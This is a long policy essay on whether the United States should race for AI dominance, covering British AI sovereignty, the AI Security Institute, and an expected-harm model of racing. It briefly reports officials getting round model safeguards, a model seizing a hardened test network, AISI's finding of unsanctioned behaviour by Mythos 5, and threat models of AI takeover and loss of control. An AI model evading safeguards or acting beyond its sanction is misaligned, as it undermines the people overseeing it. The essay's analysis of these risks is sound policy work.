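After 1945 the United States was rich and strong enough to exploit its allies, but it often helped them instead. It gave western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan and opened its markets to German and Japanese companies that became serious competitors. It also withdrew its forces from France when the French government ordered them out in 1966, and left the naval base at Subic Bay in 1992, a year after the Philippine Senate rejected a new lease. By contrast, when Hungary's government tried to leave the Soviet alliance in 1956, the Soviet Union sent in tanks.

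The political scientist John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that this restraint served American interests. By working through common institutions, the United States gave weaker countries some assurance that it would not abandon or dominate them, so they had less reason to resist its leadership.

It treated other countries much worse. The CIA helped overthrow the governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. In *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke, another political scientist, counts 64 covert American attempts to change foreign governments during the Cold War and six open ones. Elections did little to prevent the covert operations, because most voters did not know about them.

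Secrecy also weakened checks on the government at home. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI infiltrated and harassed political groups in a programme called COINTELPRO, and in 1964 it sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. After the attacks of September 2001, the National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls. In both cases the country eventually corrected itself. Congress investigated the intelligence agencies in the 1970s and created a court to supervise surveillance in 1978. In 2015 an appeals court ruled the collection of phone records unlawful, and Congress ended it.

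Each correction took more than a decade and began when somebody broke the law. Burglars stole the FBI's files from an office in Pennsylvania in 1971, and Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked the National Security Agency's documents in 2013. If AI systems had done Snowden's job, nobody in his position would have seen the documents and decided to leak them, and Congress would have needed another way to learn about the secret programme.

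The most recent evidence is also mixed. In January 2026, Trump ordered the operation to seize Maduro without asking Congress first. The same month he threatened tariffs on European allies who opposed his demand for Greenland, but dropped the threat within days when they resisted. In February the Supreme Court struck down the sweeping tariffs he had begun imposing under emergency powers about a year earlier.

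The United States has restrained itself most dependably towards countries that had bargaining power, and in matters that the public could see. Dominance would take away much of that bargaining power, and AI would make secrecy easier. The good American record with allies is therefore weaker evidence of how the United States would behave if it dominated AI than if it only led.

### Safeguards on a leading state

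Several writers have proposed ways to make a lead safer, though few of these safeguards exist yet. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions, even when a government official orders them. Davidson and colleagues want military systems to refuse illegal orders too. They also want several branches of government to have access to strong AI so that the executive can't outmatch the rest.

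| Safeguard | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | No federal law requires it; some companies train models to refuse certain abuses of power |
| Equal access for Congress and the courts | No guarantee; a 2025 agreement offered Claude Gov to all three branches |
| Outside audits of laboratories | Promised by companies, but voluntary at federal level |
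| Independent checks on government use | Courts, congressional committees and inspectors general exist, with few powers designed for AI |
| Limits on how much military AI one person can direct | None in law |
| Warrants for purchased data | The House passed a bill in 2024, but it did not become law |
| Allied vetoes over dangerous uses | None |

The D.C. Circuit's ruling complicates the first safeguard. Military AI that obeyed the law would have to be trained to refuse some orders, and the majority treated training restrictions into a model as a possible security risk. In principle, a model that refused only illegal orders would still permit "all lawful uses", but somebody has to decide what is legal before the model acts. If the Pentagon wanted its own lawyers to decide, it could exclude any supplier whose model refused orders they had approved. Congress could fix this by requiring military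 AI to refuse clearly illegal orders, so that developers who trained it to do so would be following the law.

Congress and the courts could lose shared access just as easily if it depends on the executive. The General Services Administration, which arranged the 2025 agreement to offer Claude Gov to all three branches, is an executive agency. On the day of Trump's order, it suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform. Congress and the courts would be safer with their own contracts, budgets and technical staff.

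Independent oversight can also disappear quickly. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies. Within days he removed the three Democratic members of the board that reviews counterterrorism surveillance, which left it without enough members to do much of its work.

An allied veto has one precedent, the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Britain consented in July 1945, before the attacks on Japan, and gave up its veto in 1948, when it wanted American cooperation on atomic energy. The Netherlands and Japan would be in a better position to keep a veto because they supply vital chipmaking equipment.

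## What the argument means for the United Kingdom

Britain has less to bargain with than the Netherlands or Japan, and it cannot realistically lead in frontier AI by itself. It can help the United States lead, or try to depend less on the United States and China, and so far its government has tried to do both.

### What Britain has

Britain's AI industry is large by European standards. According to Hindustan Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI*, British technology start-ups had raised over $14.5 billion in venture capital by June 2026, more than start-ups in all the other major European markets combined. But the £6 billion of AI infrastructure pledges that the government celebrated that month was about 1 per cent of what four American companies were likely to spend on capital investment that year.

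The state owns very little computing power. Isambard-AI in Bristol, its best-known AI supercomputer, has about 5,400 advanced NVIDIA chips, less than 1 per cent of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025. When the government offered computing time to start-ups, it received over 200 applications for more than 67 million chip-hours in three months, according to TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much, even if it did nothing else.

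Private companies have been slow to fill the gap, partly because industrial energy costs about four times as much in Britain as in Texas. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, says Britain needs around six times its current computing power just to meet basic requirements. The Straits Times' *Britain’s reliance on US cloud giants alarms its politicians* (2026) reports that Scotland has nevertheless paused 24 large data-centre projects.

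Britain's best asset in AI is its people, but many of them work for American companies. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014. Shehadi (2026) reports in *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* that Anthropic plans London offices for 800 staff and that OpenAI will double its London staff of 200. These jobs bring Britain wages, taxes and expertise, but they give it no say over who may use the models.

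Public services depend on American companies too. Amazon and Microsoft supply up to 80 per cent of the cloud services that the government buys, according to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons technology committee. She told Bloomberg that the US Cloud Act gives Washington a "kill switch". The act mainly makes companies hand over data, and a president who wanted to cut Britain off would be more likely to use export controls or sanctions. Her worry is still reasonable, because Washington used export controls on AI models in June 2026.

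### From "AI maker" to AI sovereignty

In January 2025 the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, and said Britain would be an "AI maker, not an AI taker". It promised to increase public computing power twentyfold by 2030, speed up data-centre building in "AI growth zones", and set up a unit to back British AI companies.

In September 2025, Britain and the United States signed a non-binding Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear power, and American companies pledged £31 billion of investment. The United States suspended work on the deal that December during a trade dispute that included Britain's tax on digital companies. In April 2026, OpenAI paused Stargate UK, one of the main projects announced alongside the deal, and blamed energy costs and uncertainty over copyright law.

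By June the growth zones were still "little more than labels", according to the Hindustan Times article. The programme to back British companies had made more progress. The government opened a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund in April and has since announced a further £140 million, according to *Public sector worryingly dependent on US tech*, from the British think tank IPPR. In an open letter, technology executives asked for at least £20 billion over five years, according to IT Pro's *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*. Some of their companies would receive part of the money. Even £4 billion a year would be less than 1 per cent of what the four American companies spend.

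Ministers have accepted that Britain won't match American spending. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, defined AI sovereignty as "reducing over-dependencies" in the areas that matter most to the country. That goal is more realistic than becoming an AI maker, but Britain is still far from reaching it. IPPR examined £19.2 billion of public spending with the 150 largest technology suppliers and found that only 15 per cent went to companies it counted as fully British.

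### The AI Security Institute

The government founded the AI Security Institute, or AISI, in November 2023 to test advanced models. It costs roughly $80 million a year, judging by a comparison in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The American equivalent gets about an eighth of that, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. AISI is therefore one of the few places where the public can learn what government testers have found.

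AISI's latest test, published on 1 December 2026, used a simulated company network called Zero Energy that was built to resist attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gained control of the protected research systems in every completed run, at a typical cost of $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The test was easier than a real attack would be, because nobody was defending the network, one of Windows' main protections was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

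AISI also ran the models with their safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers can't do this, and AISI relies on the companies for the access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released, but notes that it has no legal power to make a company share a model.

The institute's influence is easiest to see in London. On 30 November it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it said this was highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute as saying there was "no reliable evidence" that present safety methods would work on much more capable systems. Burnham cited the letter to Parliament the same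 day. He announced a cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). AISI can clearly influence a British government with its evidence, but it can't stop an American company from training or releasing a model.

### What happened when Washington restricted access

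In June 2026, Washington briefly restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did not exempt Britain. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department acted days after the models' release, once officials had found ways round their safeguards. Until the restrictions ended, AISI could not study the models and British companies could not use them to find flaws in their own software.

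On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time AISI had been left out of testing an Anthropic model before release. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it the same month.

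On 22 September, Burnham announced a new AI defence partnership with the United States. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an American official's explanation: "Because they're American companies".

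The request may amount to a delay rather than a ban. In an executive order of June 2026, President Trump asked companies to give the government up to 30 days with a model before sharing it with other trusted partners, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*. If AISI counted as a trusted partner, it might still see most models before the public did. But the United States would decide whether it counted, and a month's delay would matter a lot if the model could break into networks.

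### Staying close to Washington

The case for being America's junior partner is that Britain needs somebody else's frontier AI if it can't build its own, and the United States is an ally with which it already shares intelligence and nuclear technology. Britain would also be safer if America's lead deterred China and Russia. Because it is outside the European Union, Britain can make its own arrangements with Washington. Under the September partnership, a British defence task force and the Pentagon's AI office are to develop compatible systems for protecting infrastructure, including sea lanes and airspace, according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*.

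But a junior partner has little protection if Washington restricts access. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) compares relying on American AI with relying on Trident, the American-made missiles that carry Britain's nuclear warheads. The missiles are aboard British submarines, so they would remain usable for some time if the United States withdrew support, but a company could switch off a model running on its own servers the same day.

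The United States has shut Britain out of a major technology before. British scientists helped to build the first atomic bombs, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which stopped the United States from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. Close cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own atomic and hydrogen bombs. A British frontier model would be the modern equivalent of those bombs, but Britain is spending far too little to build one.

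British and American interests can also diverge. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) describes how Burnham wants the G20 to agree common AI standards, while Trump rejects global rules. If Britain relied on the United States for its models, it would risk losing them each time it pushed for such standards.

### Specialising in what others need

A second strategy is for Britain to become very good at a few things, above all testing AI models. This costs little by the standards of AI, and it gives other governments a reason to listen to a country that owns no frontier laboratory. Ten other countries have set up institutes similar to AISI, often with British help. Burnham is offering AISI's expertise to more governments, and AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting. If governments adopted them, Britain would shape how companies everywhere test their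 models.

The Institute for Public Policy Research concludes that chip design and AI applications give Britain little bargaining power. The government has a plan to support British chip firms, and Cambridge-based Arm designs processors that companies use worldwide, but the Japanese group SoftBank owns most of Arm.

If the US government blocked access to new models, the AI Security Institute (AISI) could still test models already on sale and those that anyone can download. Open models trail closed ones by months, so AISI's warnings about the most dangerous abilities would come late. British organisations could run open models on their own computers, where no foreign government could switch them off. But the two leading open models that AISI tested were Chinese, so using them would replace some of Britain's dependence on the United States with dependence on China.

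A tester that needs a company's permission to examine its models has a reason to soften its findings. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has so far published unflattering results, including a report on unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5, but a legal right of access would make it easier to keep doing so.

### Bargaining with other middle-sized countries

IPPR wants Britain to build an alliance of middle powers that could jointly negotiate for access to AI and a say in its oversight. In his foreword to its report, the former minister Darren Jones names France, Germany, Japan and South Korea as natural allies. Unlike Amodei's entente, which would gather countries behind the American lead, this alliance would bargain with the United States. Its members could withhold memory chips or chipmaking equipment if the United States withheld AI models.

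For Britain, the weakness of this plan is that other countries have the strongest leverage. Japan would have to risk its relationship with the United States, on which its defence depends, to get models for Britain. It might do so if it feared being cut off next, but a threat to withhold equipment would also harm the companies that sell it. A sudden restriction like June's would probably end while the allies were still consulting one another.

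A coalition of buyers looks easier to form. In November 2026 Australia announced that frontier AI companies would have to accept independent evaluation to operate there. The law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the government has yet to draft the law or decide which models it would cover. A company might leave Australia rather than comply, but it would be much less willing to leave Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and the European Union together.

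A determined White House could still defeat this rule. If American law forbade Anthropic to share a model and British law required it to, Anthropic would have to keep the model out of Britain. The rule would work better against a voluntary request like the one in September, because the company could say that British law left it no choice.

Britain can pursue more than one of these strategies. It could agree joint testing rules, which would give AISI the legal access it lacks, while continuing to cooperate with the United States on defence. Those rules would not guarantee British access to the models themselves, so Britain would still rely mostly on American goodwill for that, with open models as a fallback.

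### Whether British institutions would check misuse better

Britain's checks on government power would matter if the British government used powerful AI itself, or if Britain ever had a larger share in controlling it, but they would not restrain the US government.

Parliament can pass or repeal any law by a simple majority, and no British court can strike down an Act of Parliament. Britain could therefore adopt something like Amodei's limits on surveillance in weeks, without a constitutional amendment, but a later government could repeal them just as fast. In April 2024, five months after the Supreme Court ruled that Rwanda was not a safe place to send asylum seekers, Parliament passed an Act declaring it safe.

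The Human Rights Act of 1998 works within the same limits. Judges can stop officials from violating people's rights, unless an Act of Parliament clearly requires it. They can also declare that an Act is incompatible with human rights, but it stays in force until Parliament changes it. A declaration can be enough to bring about that change if the government is sensitive to the embarrassment. In 2004 the Law Lords made such a declaration about detaining foreign terrorism suspects without trial, and Parliament replaced the scheme within months.

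British law on bulk data is stricter than American law in one respect. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the intelligence agencies collect communications and personal records on a huge scale, but a minister must issue a warrant and a senior judge must approve it. An agency generally needs a warrant to keep and search a large personal dataset even if it bought the data, which closes much of the gap that worried Anthropic in the United States. The rule does not cover the police, and since 2024 the agencies have had a lighter procedure for data that people have little reason to think private, though an AI system could learn a great deal by combining such data.

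The Act also allows secret orders to companies. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British customers after reportedly receiving one. American officials objected, and the British government reportedly narrowed its demand to British users. In this case the United States seems to have done more than Parliament to limit British surveillance.

Britain's greatest advantage may be that it can remove a leader quickly. Conservative MPs forced out two prime ministers in 2022, whereas the US Senate has never convicted and removed a president. But a prime minister whose party stays loyal faces fewer obstacles than a president, because the same majority controls both the government and lawmaking.

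One old British check on the army would not work on military robots. Since 1689 the law has required Parliament's consent for an army in peacetime. Parliament now gives this consent through an Armed Forces Act that it must keep renewing, and if the Act lapsed, soldiers would lose their legal duty to obey orders. MPs could refuse to pay for military robots, but those already in service would still carry out their commanders' orders if the Act lapsed.

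## Weighing the dangers against each other

A government deciding whether to race has to compare three bad outcomes. A rival might come to dominate it, its own side might become dominant and abuse that power, or the race might end in a major war or AI that nobody can control. Advocates of racing hope to make a rival's dominance less likely, but racing also makes the other two outcomes more likely. Showing that one outcome would be terrible is therefore not enough to decide whether to race.

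### A break-even rule

The usual way to compare uncertain harms is to multiply each harm by its probability. Racing is worth it only if the fall in the chance of rival dominance, times its harm, exceeds the rise in the chance of misuse, times its harm, plus the rise in the chance of catastrophe, times its harm. In symbols:

*r* × *R* > *m* × *M* + *c* × *C*

The small letters are the changes in probability that racing causes, compared with not racing, and the capitals are the harms.

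Suppose, for illustration, that racing cuts the chance of rival dominance by 10 percentage points but raises the chance of misuse by 3 points and of catastrophe by 4. Assume also that rival dominance has a harm of 100, misuse 80 and catastrophe 200. Racing then prevents an expected harm of 0.10 × 100 = 10. It adds 0.03 × 80 = 2.4 from misuse and 0.04 × 200 = 8 from catastrophe, or 10.4 altogether, so it does slightly more harm than it prevents.

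If catastrophe is only as harmful as rival dominance, at 100, the expected harm from racing falls to 6.4 and racing passes easily. The verdict changes when the harm of catastrophe reaches 190. Two officials could therefore agree on every fact about China and AI and still disagree about racing, because one thinks catastrophe is twice as bad as rival dominance and the other thinks they are equally bad.

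The figure for catastrophe also combines very different events. A 3-percentage-point rise in the chance of a war with a harm of 100, plus a 1-percentage-point rise in the chance of extinction with a harm of 500, would give the same expected harm of 8.

### Which numbers matter most

Leaving misuse aside, whether racing is justified depends on how bad catastrophe would be compared with rival dominance, and on how much racing lowers the probability of rival dominance for each point it adds to the probability of catastrophe. If catastrophe is ten times as bad, racing has to lower the probability of rival dominance by more than ten percentage points for every point of catastrophe risk it adds.

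People can easily overestimate how much a race would reduce the risk of rival dominance, because a rival that leads may still be unable to dominate. Suppose racing cuts the chance that China leads from 50 to 25 per cent. If a leading China would have a 40 per cent chance of dominating, racing cuts the chance of Chinese dominance by 10 percentage points. If nuclear deterrence and slow manufacturing lowered that 40 per cent to 10 per cent, the reduction would be only 2.5 points.

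The United States would also find it harder to dominate in that case, so the harm from misuse might fall by the same proportion, from 2.4 to 0.6. But people could lose control of an AI even if it wasn't powerful enough to let one country dominate the others. If the harm from catastrophe stayed at 8, the total harm from racing would be 8.6, compared with a benefit of 2.5. Doubts about decisive advantage therefore count against racing, although AI too weak to overcome deterrence might also be easier to control.

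Advocates can reply that a Chinese lead would bring its own risk of catastrophe. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's claim, in a September essay, that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". The rise in the chance of catastrophe is therefore the risk that racing adds minus the risk it removes. If racing added 6 percentage points by hurrying American laboratories but removed 2 by making a careless Chinese laboratory less likely to finish first, the rise would be 4. If it removed more than it added, most of the case against racing would fail.

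Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, accuses Amodei of forgetting about loss of control when he turns to China. The passage he quotes shows that the accusation is not quite fair. He has a stronger case that Amodei asserts more than he demonstrates about how a Chinese lead would become military domination.

### Whether domination is as bad as extinction

During the Cold War, some Americans said they would be "better dead than Red", meaning that defeat by communists would be worse than nuclear war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that officials who reason this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. The break-even rule shows how they might reach that decision. Suppose catastrophe is no worse than domination, and racing would cut the chance of domination by 20 percentage points. If the harm from misuse is the same as before,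 a government could accept a rise of up to 17.6 points in the chance of catastrophe.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would prefer a standard closer to the one they attribute to the physicist Arthur Compton. When Manhattan Project scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, he set the highest acceptable chance at three in a million. The 4-point rise in the example is about 13,000 times that limit. Compton also compared the harms directly, writing in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending the human race.

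But physicists could calculate that the atmosphere would not burn, and nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence. Compton's limit would therefore rule out building it for now, even for a careful country with no competitors.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs leave out the possibility that extinction is ten times as bad as a rival's victory. If it were, racing in the original example would no longer be worthwhile once it raised the chance of extinction by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point.

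Andreessen ranks Chinese dominance above every other danger from AI because he puts the probability of extinction near zero, not because he thinks domination would be worse. In his 2023 essay, he dismissed the idea that AI might decide to kill people as a category error. Changing his mind would require an argument about how AI behaves, whereas an argument with someone who prefers extinction to Communist rule would be about values.

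Misuse plays a small part in the example but may deserve more weight. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect the danger of people using AI to seize power to arrive before the danger of AI taking over by itself, because a takeover is easier if the AI is helping people who already have some power.

### Whether the harm can be undone

There is good reason to rank the harm of extinction above that of domination, because extinction is permanent and a conquered country may one day free itself. How far above depends on how likely the conquered are to succeed. On average, a regime with a 10 per cent chance of falling in any decade will last 100 years, and one with a 1 per cent chance will last 1,000 years.

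AI could make the longer figure more realistic. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. They therefore judge outcomes by the expected value of the future rather than by whether recovery remains possible. By that measure, a world dictatorship that people could overthrow, but almost certainly never would, is nearly as bad as a permanent one.

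The same test applies to American misuse. Voters and courts could end it fairly soon if they still had power over the people responsible, but an American faction with a loyal machine army might be as hard to remove as a foreign conqueror. Catastrophes also differ in whether people could recover from them. The survivors of a nuclear war could rebuild, but Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that people who lost control of a superintelligence could not return to a safer system.

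Policies also differ in how easily a government can reverse them. A country that holds back this year can start racing next year, though it may have lost some of its lead by then. Once it starts racing, it may be unable to stop, because its rival will be racing too. If better evidence about AI is likely to arrive soon, this difference is a reason to wait for it before starting a race.

### Whose losses count

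Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish two claims that advocates of racing often conflate: that racing serves a nation's own interest, and that it is morally right. If everyone's interests count, the second claim requires that the nation's victory be much better for the world.

The difference is clearest in the figures for misuse. American courts and elections mainly protect Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's population. Suppose that racing raises the chance of serious misuse by 3 points if only Americans count, but by 6 points if foreigners count as well. The expected harm from misuse then doubles to 4.8, and the total in the original example rises from 10.4 to 12.8. If the harm of a catastrophe is only 100, though, the total is 8.8 and racing still passes, so taking the world's point of view doesn't settle the question by itself.

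A government owes more to its own citizens than to foreigners, and may reasonably give its citizens' losses extra weight. Ignoring foreigners' losses entirely is harder to justify, especially for a policy that its supporters defend as protecting the free world.

Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control as a public cost, because it threatens the country that built the AI as much as it threatens that country's rival. Even a selfish government therefore has to take it into account. They also point out that the people who run a government have interests of their own. An American president's party faces another presidential election within four years, so it may prefer a policy that looks strong now to one that prevents a disaster in ten years.

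### How the rival responds

Comparing racing with not racing while holding the rival's behaviour fixed can make racing look much better than it is. Suppose China has a 25 per cent chance of dominating if it races alone, 10 per cent if the United States races too, and none if China doesn't race. An American official who is certain that China will race would conclude that racing cuts the chance of Chinese dominance by 15 points.

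Now suppose China's choice depends partly on America's, so that China has a 40 per cent chance of racing if the United States holds back and a 90 per cent chance if the United States races. The chance of Chinese dominance is then 10 per cent if the United States holds back (0.4 × 25) and 9 per cent if it races (0.9 × 10). Almost all of the benefit of racing has gone, because an American decision to race makes China much more likely to race too.

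Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect this kind of reaction. They are less sure that racing would then be in China's interest, but a mistaken belief that it was would be enough to start a race. The size of the effect is unknown. If Chinese leaders would make the same choice whatever Washington did, the official's simpler calculation would be right.

### Acting on disputed probabilities

Nobody has measured any of these probabilities. Roussel and colleagues take their 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from surveys that disagree widely. Median estimates for human extinction are around 5 per cent, while an older survey gave a combined 31 per cent for bad or extremely bad outcomes. These surveys also covered advanced AI in general, whereas a government needs to know how much of the danger comes from racing, which is probably a smaller number.

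A government can still make a decision when its advisers disagree. Suppose an optimistic adviser thinks racing would raise the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and a pessimistic one thinks 10, with everything else as in the original example. Racing is worth the risk on the optimist's estimate but clearly not on the pessimist's. If the government takes a weighted average of the two, racing is worth the risk only if the pessimist's estimate gets less than about 31 per cent of the weight. The government therefore has reason to be cautious if it thinks there is a fair chance that the pessimist is right, even if it doesn't believe him.

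Rendall and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the size of the possible loss. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares ignoring the danger to driving towards a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol first. But an official who cannot rule out permanent Chinese domination may think that outcome would be catastrophic too, so caution alone does not tell a government which danger to avoid.

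Some measures are worth taking on almost anyone's estimates of the dangers. Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share what they learn about controlling AI, even with rivals, since no country wants another to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use nuclear weapons without authorisation. Sharing safety methods could lower the chance of catastrophe without doing much to change who leads. But AI that reliably obeys its owners is also more useful to owners who want to abuse it.

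### Four policies compared

The same method can compare several policies by adding up the expected harm of each. The percentages in this table are also invented. The difference between racing and slowing down unilaterally is the same as in the original example. "Catastrophe" includes disasters caused by any country's AI.

| Policy | Chance of rival dominance | Chance of misuse | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm if catastrophe counts 200 | Expected harm if catastrophe counts 100 |
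|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race without limits | 5% | 6% | 10% | 29.8 | 19.8 |
| Hold a lead and spend it on safety | 8% | 5% | 6% | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Slow down alone | 15% | 3% | 6% | 29.4 | 23.4 |
| Seek agreement first, and it holds | 4% | 3% | 3% | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Seek agreement first, and it fails | 10% | 5% | 7% | 28.0 | 21.0 |

The case for racing without limits is strongest when a rival is likely to dominate and will race whatever happens, and when catastrophe is either unlikely or no worse than defeat. Even then, the government has to protect its lead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a hands-off strategy whose supporters oppose both safety tests and controls on chip exports, and want American companies to keep releasing advanced models openly. Under this strategy, the United States would accept the dangers of a race while giving China much of what it needs to catch up.

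In the table, holding a lead and using it for safety beats both racing and slowing down alone, whatever level of harm is assigned to catastrophe. This result depends on the assumption that the government does use the lead this way, which cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 6 per cent. A government that kept putting off using its lead would be racing. Roussel and colleagues leave this kind of middle course between racing and slowing down out of their model, and expect it to be rational only in very specific circumstances.

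According to Bauschard, Amodei argues that the democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. This limit may be too strict, since Chinese laboratories would probably slow down too if they had fewer new American models to copy. A bigger lead is also not always safer, since Bauschard warns that Beijing might see it as "a closing window".

Slowing down alone, by more than the lead allows, is only slightly better than racing if catastrophe is weighted at 200, and worse if it is weighted at 100. It removes only the danger that American laboratories create, and it makes a Chinese lead more likely. If extinction is considered ten times as bad as domination, with catastrophe weighted at 1,000, slowing down alone is much better than racing, with an expected harm of 77.4 compared with 109.8. Holding a lead is still slightly better, at 72.

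Seeking agreement first gives by far the best result if the agreement holds. On these numbers, it is better than holding a lead if the chance of the agreement holding is above about one in four. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would probably put the chance of a voluntary halt lower than that. They argue that armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the halt.

But how harmful a failed negotiation would be depends on what the United States gives up while it negotiates. The table is based on the assumption that it loses some of its lead. If it kept its export controls and its laboratories kept working carefully, a failed negotiation would leave it in roughly the same position as if it had chosen to hold a lead, and even a small chance of success would be worth pursuing.

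MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of why a deal is easier before either country knows who will win. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything, because a fifth of a vastly richer world could give a country nearly all the wealth and medicine it could use. The argument is less persuasive for leaders who mainly want to be stronger than their rival, since only one country can be the stronger, however rich the world becomes.
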